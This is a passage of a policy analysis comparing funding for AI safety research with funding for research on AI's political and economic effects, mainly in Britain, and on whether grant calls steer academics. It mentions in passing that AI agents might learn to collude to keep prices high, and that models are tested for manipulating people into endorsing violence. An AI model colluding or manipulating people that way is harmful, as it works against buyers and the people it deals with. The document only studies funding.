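Schmidt Sciences gave political scientists less to work with. One of its questions was whether any interventions preserve human agency instead of replacing it. The question cited a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on how people could gradually lose influence over their economies and governments as AI takes over their work. The measure Schmidt Sciences suggested, however, was how much better a person and an AI system perform together. That could show that a tax inspector does better work with AI, but not whether taxpayers still have any influence over the tax office.

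All of these proposals would count as evaluation or technical methods under the five-class rule, as the economists' work on the Alignment Project probably does. The lawyer could have studied how a model interprets its instructions, but the question of who should be allowed to write them was out of scope. A law school applying alone would probably have failed the technical expertise requirement anyway.

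Schmidt Sciences justifies the programme partly by saying that companies have little commercial reason to fund basic safety science, because its benefits are spread widely. The argument applies at least as well to research on the power of AI companies, which those companies have even less reason to fund. Technical work on large models does need computing power that universities lack, while a political theorist mainly needs time, but that difference justifies giving theorists smaller grants rather than making them ineligible.

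### The joint call on systems of many agents

In June 2026 Schmidt Sciences opened another call with Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported the call. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes it as a "technical research funding call" worth up to $10 million. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences runs the call, which offers one- to two-year grants of either up to $300,000 or $300,000 to $1 million.

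Schmidt Sciences' call is about AI agents that belong to different owners and interact with each other. In an online market, buyers' agents might bargain with sellers' agents thousands of times an hour. Even if each agent passed every safety test on its own, the sellers' agents could learn to keep prices high together, or a fault in one agent could spread to the rest. The research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, asks for realistic environments for studying such markets safely, research on how networks of agents behave, stronger systems for identifying agents and recording their reputations, and ways to detect and stop harmful behaviour.

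The funders named three papers as their inspiration. Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety" discusses the safety implications if very capable AI emerges from networks of specialised agents instead of a single system. ARIA's "Scaling Trust" argues that agents able to make secure contracts without an intermediary could "preserve pluralism". The Cooperative AI Foundation's "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" argues that interacting agents fail in new ways, for example through collusion and conflict. Because all three papers come from organisations behind the call, applicants were competing to work on problems the funders had already defined. The funders were open about the papers' origins and also credited many earlier authors.

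Schmidt Sciences invited work on accountability, on resolving disputes between agents, and on identity systems, topics it said have "governance implications". It excluded "purely conceptual, philosophical, or policy-oriented contributions" with no technical element or plausible route to one. When asked what counted as out-of-scope "policy-adjacent work", the funders described it more narrowly, as research whose outcomes focus on advocating a specific policy or law. They also barred lobbying, a usual condition of American charitable funding that still allows research on regulation. A legal scholar with a technical partner could therefore have proposed a procedure for settling disputes between agents over the terms of an agreement.

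Schmidt Sciences also excluded questions of market power, this time explicitly. Its list of out-of-scope topics includes "Agentic inequality and power concentration", which it describes as a distinct agenda about who can deploy agents with what capabilities. Suppose landlords and tenants in a city negotiate rents through agents. A team could have won money to detect collusion among the landlords' agents, and its findings might have saved tenants a good deal. But if large landlords could afford much better agents than their tenants, the team could not have won money to develop a technical remedy for that.

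The funders also treated market power as a constraint. They observed that digital infrastructure tends to lock in its users, and concluded that replacing "increasingly entrenched incumbents" was less tractable than strengthening what exists. Their example of an existing protocol was A2A, which Google, one of the funders, launched in 2025. Nothing in the call suggests that Google influenced this choice, and a small grant probably could not displace an established protocol. But the call did not cover the work of an economist who thought the protocol's ownership was itself the problem.

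The call also made it harder for economists to qualify, because it excluded classical game theory models unless the applicant had a credible way to extend the results to realistic AI agents. The rule makes scientific sense, because researchers can learn little from a model in which two players choose between two moves about thousands of agents that use language and remember past dealings.

Winners will also have reasons to keep to their plans. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences normally funds large multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts, and later gifts depend partly on progress towards the goals in the proposal. A team that decided in its first year that the more interesting question was who owned the marketplace would therefore have reason to leave it for another grant. The funders expected to announce their decisions in autumn 2026, but the news list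 in mid-November included none.

### Work, the humanities and fellowships

Outside its safety programme, Schmidt Sciences also funds research on who gains and loses from AI. In January 2026 it awarded more than $3 million to 19 studies by labour economists through its AI at Work programme. Schmidt Sciences (2026) said that each would receive up to $200,000 to study how AI affects productivity, wages, employment and careers. Under the five-class rule, studies of wages and jobs are distributive but studies of productivity alone are not, and the announcement's summary doesn't give the number of each.

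These grants are the best evidence in Schmidt Sciences' record against the hypothesis, because they funded economists to do economics without requiring them to present questions about pay as questions about model behaviour. Their effect on what economists study is less clear. Schmidt Sciences supported studies already under way as well as commissioning new ones, according to Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026), so some of the money paid for work that would probably have happened anyway.

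The programme covers only part of the research on AI's distributive effects. A copy of its later call on Granted AI lists credible research design and data quality among the criteria, and mentions data partnerships. Field experiments inside firms need the firms' consent, and a company is more likely to share its records with a researcher who measures productivity than with one who asks whether it uses software to hold down pay. How profits are shared between workers and shareholders, and how AI companies compete, are hard to study with an experiment at one workplace.

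Schmidt Sciences gives more money to the humanities than to labour economics, for a different purpose. Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards $11m for AI in Humanities Research* (2025) reports that in December 2025 it awarded $11 million to up to 23 teams that will develop AI and apply it to archaeology, history, literature and similar subjects. It announced another $10 million for AI and the humanities in October 2026. One of the funded projects, described by Princeton CDH, the university's digital humanities centre, develops AI methods for finding veiled protest in 19th-century Black newspapers. Those newspapers deal with politics, but the project isn't about who controls AI. Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) RFP* called for teams with expertise and research questions from both AI and the humanities. A philosopher of technology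 might have met those criteria, but the stated focus was the digital humanities.

Schmidt Sciences also awards AI2050 fellowships to individual researchers. Schmidt Sciences (2025) made 28 scholars eligible for more than $18 million, for work such as building AI scientists, designing safer models and advancing biological and medical research. Some fellows are economists. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists the labour economist David Autor, and the 2025 fellows included Lindsey Raymond, who was due to join the economics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to MIT News. Most of the projects described for the 2026 fellows are technical. ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, reports that Francis Bach will develop a framework for auditing the actions of AI systems and Sahar Abdelnabi will study trust between agents.

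| Awards | Date | Money | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, first round | February 2025 | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| AI2050 fellowships | November 2025 | Over $18 million | 28 | $640,000 |
| AI and the humanities | December 2025 | $11 million | Up to 23 | $480,000 |
| AI at Work | January 2026 | Over $3 million | 19 | $160,000 |

Building AI tools takes engineers and computing power, while an economist with good data may need only a research assistant, so the average grant sizes don't rank the work by importance. The totals are a better guide, because Schmidt Sciences could have funded three times as many economists with the money it spent on its first safety round.

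Schmidt Sciences therefore moved some social questions to another programme and left others with no obvious programme to fund them. Suppose a hospital buys software that writes up doctors' notes. The safety programme would cover whether the software invents symptoms, if the answer would also hold for other models. AI at Work would cover what happens to the medical secretaries' pay. Neither would cover whether the secretaries, or the patients whose conversations the software records, should have had a say in buying it. A scholar could take that question to the AI2050 programme, which has supported people outside computer science, but she would need to win an individual fellowship in competition with people who are building AI scientists.

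## Who else pays for research on the politics and economics of AI?

Apart from ARIA, the safety funders offered little support for research on who should control AI, and only Schmidt Sciences' separate programme on work gave much attention to who profits from it. These gaps matter less if scholars can get funding for such research elsewhere. In Britain they could try the research councils' programmes on responsible AI, the Nuffield Foundation and, since June 2026, a government institute for the economics of AI.

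### Responsible AI at the research councils

The University of Southampton leads Responsible AI UK, a research programme funded by UKRI. The programme ran its largest competition around the time of the Bletchley summit, and applicants had to register by 15 December 2023. The call, UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*, offered up to £10 million for three to five projects, each worth between £2 million and £3.5 million.

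The organisers distanced themselves from the government's recent interest in longer-term safety issues, writing that "short to medium term risks remain outstanding". One of their three themes was law, governance and regulation, where they wanted rules that respect people's rights and noted that people have few ways to challenge automated decisions in public services. Another was harms and benefits, which included labour rights and social justice. They hoped to attract researchers from disciplines including politics, philosophy, law and sociology. A lawyer studying what patients can do when hospital software gets their notes wrong could have applied without rewriting the question as one about model behaviour.

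The conditions were harder for the lawyer to meet. The organisers would fund only projects in which technical and non-technical disciplines worked together, and they wanted to see "clear impact pathways". A university could register several ideas, but the organisers would invite only one of them to the full stage. She therefore needed a consortium, a computer scientist and her university's backing over other departments with ideas. Trade unions and charities could not apply, but they could join as partners.

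In 2024, UKRI announced the results and two smaller awards in *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. The table sorts all five awards by the same rule as the safety grants.

| Project | Lead | Money | Class | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBabLE Futures, on AI in law enforcement | Marion Oswald, Northumbria | Nearly £3.5 million | Organisations and sectors | Political |
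| Limits of language models in medicine and law | Maria Liakata, Queen Mary | About £3.5 million | Evaluation | Organisations and sectors |
| Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies | Simone Stumpf, Glasgow | About £3.5 million | Technical | Political |
| Public voices in AI | Helen Kennedy, with the Digital Good Network, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute | £750,000 | Political | – |
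| Incentives for responsible AI | Diane Coyle, The Productivity Institute | £650,000 | Organisations and sectors | Distributive |

Oswald's project is about what happens when one part of the justice system relies on another part's software. For example, a police tool might give a 70 per cent chance that two phone records belong to the same person. By the time the case reaches court, that figure may be missing from the file and the match may look like a fact. Her team is working with police forces and others on a framework for handling that uncertainty. The project counts as research on organisations because it aims to reduce such mistakes, although it also bears on what evidence the state may use against somebody.

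Only Kennedy's project centres on a political question, and it received about 6 per cent of the money. Stumpf wants to give people without a background in AI the tools to audit it themselves, which is partly about who holds power over a system. If her project counted as political, the political share would rise to more than a third.

Responsible AI UK therefore invited political and distributive questions more openly than any of the Institute's three funds did, but it still spent most of this money on making AI work properly in police forces, hospitals and courts. The systemic grants ended up with a similar mix. This weakens the case for blaming safety funders in particular for the mix, because the rule on mixed teams and the demand for visible impact would have favoured such projects even without a safety institute. Some suspicion remains because Responsible AI UK had begun to adapt to the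 AI Safety Institute by 2024, when it was also developing research to support the Institute and other bodies.

The programme has since made smaller grants, including a £200,000 round of collaboration grants. In announcing the round, RAI UK quoted a researcher who raised a distributive concern, warning that AI could widen the gender pay gap as employers adopt it. The organisers described the round as closely aligned with the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which suggests that researchers outside the safety programmes also have to describe their work in a funder's terms.

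### Money for the arts and humanities

The Arts and Humanities Research Council, part of UKRI, launched Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) in 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit, and planned to spend £15.9 million on it by 2028. Two professors at Edinburgh direct the programme in partnership with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC.

BRAID has funded individual scholars as well as large teams. It put £2.4 million into fellowships for researchers in subjects such as data ethics and copyright law to help companies, public bodies and charities with questions about responsible AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures*. Scholars who could not have used a £2 million budget, such as some philosophers, had a realistic chance of a fellowship if they were willing to work on an organisation's problem.

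For a later competition, the council wanted each project to be "an intervention designed to advance RAI in a specific context" (UKRI, *BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators*). It awarded £3.5 million to three projects (UKRI, *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors*). Jen Parker-Starbuck leads one at Royal Holloway on live music, which is partly meant to help musicians trace how others use their work and get paid for it. Another is about using AI to create and preserve works of art.

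The third, Sustainable AI Futures, is the closest to political research. Samantha Walton of Bath Spa University and her colleagues study how to govern the environmental impacts of AI, from national policy down to physical infrastructure. For example, a planning committee may have to choose between the interests of a data centre's users, who may live anywhere, and those of the nearby residents who share its water supply. Walton's team examines the tools that officials use for such decisions, including who makes the tools and what political effects they have. The team will also produce a toolkit at each level.

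### What comes after 2028?

The research councils' funding for these questions is due to end in 2028. Responsible AI UK's large projects can run until about spring of that year, and BRAID also finishes in 2028. UKRI has meanwhile made AI its biggest investment area, with £1.6 billion for 2026 to 2030, and it plans "major investments in mathematics, computer science and engineering", according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

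Innovate UK's *UKRI AI strategy makes bold choices where UK can lead the world* gives as examples explainable AI, edge computing (running AI on local devices), systems that keep a person involved, AI agents and sustainable AI. A social scientist could contribute to several of these areas, but none is mainly about power or income. Funding for technical work is also on a larger scale. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* reports that in June 2026 the government awarded up to £60 million to two laboratories, at Oxford and University College London, to develop new kinds of AI. That is more than Responsible AI UK and BRAID received together.

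Neither laboratory is a safety project. If technical research is displacing research on society at UKRI, the cause is more likely the government's desire for growth and British-made AI than its worry about dangerous models.

### Nuffield and the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation is a charity that has funded research on British social policy since 1943. It is much freer than a research council to pay for work that ministers dislike, and it has taken a direct interest in who gains from AI. It founded the Ada Lovelace Institute with a commitment of £5 million. The institute has stated its interest in redistribution more plainly than any safety funder has in a call for proposals. One of its objectives for 2025 to 2028 is to examine ways to achieve "redistribution of power and opportunity across society", according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)*.

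Nuffield spent £2.9 million on the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2025, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements* (2026). Other donors give much less. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, gave $250,000 in core support for the two years to November 2026, a few per cent of what Nuffield spends. Ada runs its own research programme, so most of this money pays for Ada's research rather than for grants to universities. In 2025, for example, it condensed six years of studies of AI in public services into two briefings for policymakers, one of them on public attitudes to government AI.

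Academics can also apply to Nuffield directly. It awarded £15.9 million in new research grants in 2025, of which £10.6 million went to universities. Science, technology and society is one of its five priority questions, but the total also covers schools, family courts, welfare and housing, and Nuffield gives no figure for AI alone. Its best-known project on AI is the Pissarides Review, which finished in 2025. The review examined how automation and AI affect people's work and well-being and recommended ways to put workers first when introducing the technology. The review counts as distributive, although part of it concerns how employers should behave.

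The Nuffield Foundation awarded £13.7 million in grants in 2022 (Nuffield Foundation, 2022) and £14.7 million in 2024, so its funding has roughly kept up with inflation.

Applications to Nuffield have grown much faster than awards. It received 514 outline applications in 2023 and 1,020 in 2025, while awards rose from 50 to 69. The success rate fell from almost one in ten to about one in fifteen, though these rates are approximate because some awards follow applications from the previous year. Researchers on every subject have been looking for money, so AI explains at most part of the rise. But a scholar of AI and power who applied to Nuffield in 2025 had about the same odds as an applicant to the systemic grants or the Alignment Project, so Nuffield was not an easy alternative to the safety funders.

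### The £23 million for the economics of AI

Rachel Reeves, then the chancellor, announced an AI economics institute in March 2026. LBC's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to ‘come to the UK’* describes its task as monitoring productivity and jobs. The Treasury and the science department launched the AI Economics Institute on 8 June with a considerably wider remit.

The prospectus from the AI Economics Institute (2026) lists questions that would clearly fall into the distributive class. They include how AI changes the division of income between workers and the owners of capital, how that affects households at different income levels, and whether AI concentrates markets and profits in fewer firms. The institute also wants to know what conditions would produce "pro-worker AI". Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics who co-directs a centre on inequality at the Massachusetts Institute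 of Technology.

In October 2026 the government added £23 million over three years, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about £7.7 million a year. The Treasury also mentions £10 million a year for research on how AI will reshape jobs and industry. The difference of about £2.3 million a year is probably money the institute already had.

It is uncertain how much of this money will reach universities. The institute copies the AI Security Institute's design, with researchers on the government's staff, and it has taken over an existing government unit on the future of work. It promises to "commission high-quality external research", but neither founding document sets aside a share of the money for it. If a third of the new money went to outside academics, they would receive about £2.6 million a year, roughly what BRAID spends. The institute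 could also help academics get access to government records. It is working with the tax authority and the statistics office to find out which records researchers could use, and these may be more useful to a labour economist than a grant.

The institute's work with AI companies raises a harder problem, because economists need help from the firms whose market power an honest study of concentration would have to examine. The institute's launch document includes a joint statement with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, who will sit on a working group to speed up the research. These companies know better than anybody how people use their models. If the institute found that a few model providers take most of the gains from automating accountancy, it would have to publish that while asking the same firms for next year's data. Tax and company records offer some protection, because the government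 can use them to study profits without the companies' permission.

The institute covers political questions only indirectly. Its economists could measure how many call-centre workers a bank replaced and how much its profits rose, but they would not ask whether the workers should have had a veto. The two departments describe it as "not a policy-setting body", with an agenda that follows the government's policy questions. A scholar studying whether the government itself has too much power over AI would have to go elsewhere.

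Even so, the AI Economics Institute is strong evidence that the British government funds more than evaluation and technical work. The rest of the package still clearly favours AI security. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology industry's trade body techUK, puts funding for AI security at more than £415 million, about 18 times the institute's funding. Most of that larger sum will pay for laboratories and cyber-defence, however, so it is a poor measure of what academics in either field will receive.

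Companies pay for some of this research directly. In 2026 OpenAI launched an Economic Research Exchange to support outside research on AI's effects on workers and firms. Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses* does not state the amount of funding, but reports that the program emphasizes evidence over "theoretical debate". Economists who study OpenAI's market power might hesitate to apply.

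### Canada and the United States

CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, runs a research programme for Canada's AI safety institute. The two Amii researchers and two at the Vector Institute in Toronto won Alignment Project grants through that programme in February 2026, according to Amii. By joining the British-led fund, CIFAR put Canadian money behind research goals that the AI Security Institute had set. Both Amii projects are about the models themselves. The four grants went to the kind of work the British fund wanted, though they are too few to characterise the whole programme.

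Some philanthropists interested in AI governance also prefer to fund evaluation. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, made five grants totalling more than $1 million from its global catastrophic risks fund in the first half of 2026. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists three for evaluation, which received about two-thirds of the money. The largest, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests whether models will manipulate people into endorsing violence.

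Founders Pledge made the other two grants to change policy, not to study who ought to make decisions about AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, and Future Matters, in Berlin, received about $300,000 to coordinate some 130 organisations. The fund is small and this was only one half-year, but the grants illustrate how a donor can be interested in governance without funding political scientists.

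British funding totals are a poor guide to funding in the United States. UKRI did not allow foreign universities to apply for its large projects, so American political scientists depend on the US National Science Foundation, private American foundations and their own universities. A cut at the National Science Foundation, or a large new programme from a few foundations, could change what they study far more than any British funding call. The comparison below is therefore mainly about Britain, and includes Schmidt Sciences only because British academics can apply to it.

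### How do the sums compare?

The table gives average yearly amounts. If a funder made a single round of awards and didn't publish how long they last, the last column gives the total instead. Dollars are converted at about 75p.

| Programme | Total and period | Status | Average a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Society, politics and economics** | | | |
| Responsible AI UK | £31–35 million, four or five years from 2023 | Announced | £6–9 million |
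| BRAID | £15.9 million, 2022–28 | Announced | £2.7 million |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | £2.9 million, 2025 | Spent | £2.9 million |
| Nuffield research grants, all subjects | £15.9 million, 2025 | Awarded | £15.9 million |
| ARIA's social science strand | £3.4 million, up to 18 months | Awarded | £2.3 million |
| Schmidt Sciences' AI at Work | Over $3 million, January 2026 | Awarded | £2.2 million (one round) |
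| AI Economics Institute | £23 million, three years | Announced | £7.7 million |
| **Safety and security** | | | |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £4 million, 12 months | Announced, 20 grants made | £4 million |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million, from March 2025 | Announced | £5 million (one round) |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, from February 2026 | Announced, 60 grants made | £27 million (one round) |
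| Rest of ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £56 million, 2024–27 | Announced | £14 million |
| Schmidt Sciences' first safety round | $10 million, February 2025 | Awarded | £7.5 million (one round) |
| AI Security Institute's extra money | £120 million, no period given | Announced | Unknown |

(Responsible AI UK has a range because the published accounts differ. UKRI gives its length as four years and King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* gives five, and the higher total probably includes £4 million that UKRI added in 2024.)

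Responsible AI UK, BRAID and Ada together provide £12–14 million a year, though this may count some money twice because Ada takes part in BRAID. The AI Security Institute's three funds total £36 million, or £18 million a year if the grants are spent over two years. With the technical parts of ARIA's programme, public and partner money for safety comes to about £32 million a year, more than twice the money for responsible AI.

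The ratio is very rough, and it overstates the money for political and distributive questions. Most of what Responsible AI UK has funded is about using AI safely, as were half of the systemic grants. If only a tenth of its yearly money went to political or distributive work, that tenth plus all of Ada's money and half of BRAID's would total about £5 million a year.

### Did the money fall, hold or rise?

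In Britain, funding for responsible AI research doesn't appear to have fallen. It rose shortly before the first safety grants, when the research councils launched BRAID in 2022 and Responsible AI UK in 2023, and then held because the councils had promised it for several years. UKRI added to Responsible AI UK in 2024, after the AI Safety Institute had opened. If the safety grants had directly displaced this work, one would expect a cut at about that time.

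Funding for distributive questions has since risen. Schmidt Sciences funded 19 studies of AI and work in January 2026, and the AI Economics Institute will have more to spend each year than Ada and BRAID combined. Most of this money came after the safety funders had made their largest awards, so it can't have affected what academics chose to study in 2024 and 2025. In those two years, an economist who wanted to study AI and wages could apply to Nuffield or for her research council's ordinary grants, but had few other AI-specific options.

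Funding for research on political questions has probably stayed level. ARIA's four projects are the main addition since 2023, and they are nearly over. Ada continues, but its budget can support few academics. If no successor to Responsible AI UK and BRAID appears by 2028, funding in this area will shrink, and the economics institute won't make up the difference.

Funding for research on AI and society has not fallen, but it now makes up a smaller share of AI governance funding. In early 2024 most new British grants related to AI governance came from the responsible AI programmes. Two years later most came from the safety funders. A head of department deciding whom to hire would notice this shift, because the larger sums also bring doctoral students, computing power and a chance of renewal.

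These figures leave out enough to change the answer. They exclude the ordinary grants that research councils make to academics who propose their own topics. The Economic and Social Research Council may have funded a dozen studies of AI and inequality outside any named programme, which could only be found by reading its award lists. The figures also exclude salaries. A laboratory that evaluates models can't run without a grant, but a political theorist can write a book about who should license AI in the research time her university already pays for. Her work wouldn't appear in any funder's accounts. If universities cut that time to save money, there would be less research on power even if funders' calls stayed the same.

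## Did the calls change what academics study?

A funder can redirect its spending within a year, but academics change subject more slowly. Several research teams have tried to measure how slowly by comparing scientists who won grants on topics a funder chose with similar scientists who didn't. Most of their samples come from medicine, engineering and the natural sciences, so their results suggest what to expect from the AI safety grants but can't show what those grants did.

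### The price of a change of direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied targeted calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each call set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. The NIH also ran open competitions, in which scientists proposed their own topics.

Myers measured how close each call was to a scientist's existing work by comparing the call's objectives with the scientist's past papers. His algorithm scores two texts as similar if both often use terms that are rare elsewhere, so a shared "dengue" counts for much more than a shared "patient". He compared about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and scientists applied in only about one pair in 1,800.

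Scientists were more likely to apply when the topic was closer to their own work and when the budget was larger. Myers used this to estimate how much more money it takes to make a scientist as likely to apply for a distant topic as for a familiar one. He found that it took a fourfold rise in expected funding to offset a change of one standard deviation in direction. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of his paper, puts that at an extra $1 million a year.

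One standard deviation is a small step. In his appendix, Myers gives the example of an economist who has just studied economies of scale in drug discovery. Her likely next projects, from nearest to furthest, are the advantages of size in pharmaceutical research, alliances between drug companies, and the effect of Medicare on drug development. Each is about one standard deviation further away than the one before. A labour lawyer who takes up model evaluation moves much further than one standard deviation.

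Myers also checked whether winners did the research they had promised. Reviewers grade NIH proposals by scientific field, but the proposals then compete for money from institutes organised largely by disease. One of two equally good proposals can therefore be funded because its institute had more money that year, which makes the rejected proposal a fair comparison. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. In his 2019 summary, Myers wrote that both effects faded after four to five years.

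By this yardstick the safety grants were small. A systemic grant of £200,000 for a year is about $270,000, roughly a quarter of the price of one small step. The odds were also worse, with fewer than 7 per cent of applications for the systemic grants succeeding, compared with nearly half the targeted applications in the sample Myers used to measure the effects of winning. At those odds, the expected value of applying for a £200,000 grant is about £13,000 for the average applicant. Only the upper tier of Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call, where grants start at $1 million, clearly reaches the sums Myers considered.

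His price estimates may be too high for AI, though. NIH staff told him that they used targeted calls to fund topics that scientists were neglecting. Testing language models was not neglected in 2025, and computer scientists who were already moving towards it needed little encouragement. Biomedical scientists also have to replace equipment when they change direction, and single items often cost more than $100,000. Lawyers don't have that expense, though they still have to learn a new subject.

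Myers measured distance from a scientist's past publications, so his estimates of what it costs to redirect scientists apply to people who already have some. Doctoral students have no earlier direction to give up, so a grant that pays for two of them may steer research more than one that pays for their professor's time, and the effect could last for the students' whole careers.

### Winners, losers and people who never applied

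British evidence is consistent with Myers's. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied 10,475 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched recipients whose funder had chosen the topic with similar recipients who had chosen their own, and used citations to sort the papers each person published before, during and after the grant into topics. Recipients working on the funder's topics changed direction more, but both groups tended to return towards their original interests when the grant ended.

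Evidence from Norway and Switzerland gives less support to the idea that calls steer research. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, the Research on Research Institute's summary of its own study, reports no clear evidence that researchers on targeted grants changed topics more, or more abruptly, than researchers on open ones. Schneider's conference abstract, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, appears to describe the same project and mentions 100 targeted programmes, including some from a Danish foundation.

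RoRI also found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, while the same researchers' other papers changed much less. A roboticist might publish two papers on safe agents with the Institute's money and eight others on her usual topics. Anyone who counted only the two funded papers would overestimate how much the Institute had changed her research. The study covers only publications, and RoRI warns that "targeted" programmes differ so much in purpose that their effects may differ as well.

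*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) gives less support to the idea that grant money changes what academics study. It examines calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research and compares how far winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who hadn't applied moved their research towards the topic of the call. Applicants moved more than non-applicants, but winners moved no more than rejected applicants.

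Writing a proposal may itself change what academics study, because it makes them read a new literature and find new collaborators, and some then pursue the idea without the grant. Alternatively, the applicants may already have been moving towards the topic and would have continued without any call. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have separated these explanations. The AI Security Institute rejected about 280 applications for its systemic grants. If the first explanation is right, it influenced many more teams than it funded, but if the second is right, it may have influenced hardly any.

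Myers found a difference between funded and rejected applicants and the Swedish study didn't, but the results can be reconciled. Rejected Swedish applicants may have found money elsewhere, and differences in field or grant size could also explain the gap. Both results fit the expectation that, in AI, most applicants already work on topics close to the call, some move slightly closer, and many drift back unless their grant is renewed.

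None of these studies measures displacement, because they follow individuals and not the balance of subjects in a whole department.

### Counting papers on AI safety and AI ethics

In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller published "Mind the Gap!", an analysis of who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. According to bradleclerc's blog post on the results, *Closing the Gap*, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community or the other. Five per cent of papers accounted for 85 per cent of the contact between the two, and removing the top 1 per cent of bridging authors would disconnect the communities completely.

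The blogger argues that funding causes much of this separation. He reports that the American donor Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supplied about 60 per cent of the $110–130 million in outside money that went to AI safety in 2024, while ethics researchers depended on universities, government agencies and progressive foundations. He gives the example of a researcher who wants to examine a language model's internal workings to find out how it encodes racial bias. He thinks safety funders would find the subject too political and ethics funders would find the method too technical.

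Funders plausibly contributed to the split between AI safety and ethics research, since Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call excluded research on bias that was not tied to its own questions. But the split may have come first. If safety and ethics researchers already had different methods and concerns, donors would have funded whichever existing community they preferred.

The newer funders can't have done much to create it. The first systemic grants began in February 2025, the same month Schmidt Sciences announced its first awards, and Roytburg and Miller published ten months later. Few papers from either programme could have been written, reviewed and counted by then.

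The labels "safety" and "ethics" also do not match the political and distributive classes used here. Much ethics research, such as bias audits, counts as evaluation, and a safety researcher's paper on licensing AI models would count as political. Safety papers could therefore grow in number much faster than ethics papers while research on power held steady.

Even a well-sorted count of papers would be hard to interpret, because so much else happened at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit, and from then on a doctoral student could run experiments on a capable model for a few pounds. AI companies hired researchers who could test models, and supervisors noticed the demand. Newspapers and ministers took up the subject. Any of these changes would have increased the number of papers on evaluation even without the grants.

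A comparison between countries could control for some of these causes. Academics in most rich countries could use the same models and read the same news, but British universities had much easier access to British grants. If, for example, evaluation papers rose by 40 per cent in Britain and by 35 per cent in similar countries, the grants could explain at most five percentage points of the British rise. The comparison would work best for the systemic grants, which only British organisations could lead, and badly for the Alignment Project, which funded teams in eight countries.

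In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced a large effort in the opposite direction. Their coalition, Humanity AI, plans to spend $500 million over five years. The blogger lists its subjects as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Its budget of about £75 million a year is at least five times that of Responsible AI UK, BRAID and the Ada Lovelace Institute combined. It is unclear how much will go to universities, but if funders do steer academics, American research on AI and work, or AI and democracy, should grow noticeably faster than British research over the next few years.

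### Six grant holders before and after

Following individual researchers shows more about the calls' effects than counting papers does. If a researcher was already working on the funded question before the call opened, that suggests the funder selected existing work, or that the researcher relabelled it if only the wording changed afterwards. If both the question and the object of study are new, the grant may well have steered the research, though the researcher might have made the same change without it.

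| Grant holder | Fund | Before the award | Funded work | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Macrae | Systemic grants | How airlines learn from near misses | How to investigate AI incidents | Selection |
| Ruth Chang | Systemic grants | A theory of hard choices | The same theory in AI decisions | Selection |
| Gina Neff | Systemic grants | Draft legislation on AI at work | Helping union members monitor AI risks | Selection, perhaps with relabelling |
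| Markus Brill | ARIA | The theory of voting | How a society can consent to AI risks | Selection, with a small step towards AI |
| Aylin Caliskan | Schmidt Sciences | Social bias in language software | Motivated reasoning in language models | Mild steering or relabelling |
| Bei Jiang | Alignment Project | Statistical methods | Rare failures of language models | Possibly steering |

The effect of the calls is easiest to judge for Macrae and Chang. Macrae published a book on risk and near misses in airlines in 2014, and by 2022 he was analysing a fatal crash involving a self-driving car in much the same way. Chang has defended her idea of parity since the early 2000s. The Institute paid both to apply long-standing ideas to AI, which Macrae had already started doing.

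Neff's award looked more ambiguous, but the dates make it less likely that the call turned her from legislation towards monitoring risks. The TUC published its draft bill on AI and employment rights in April 2024, six months before the Institute opened the call. She had finished her work on the bill, so helping union members deal with AI looks like a natural next step. The word "systemic" in her project's title may well be relabelling, since a trade unionist would probably not have chosen it.

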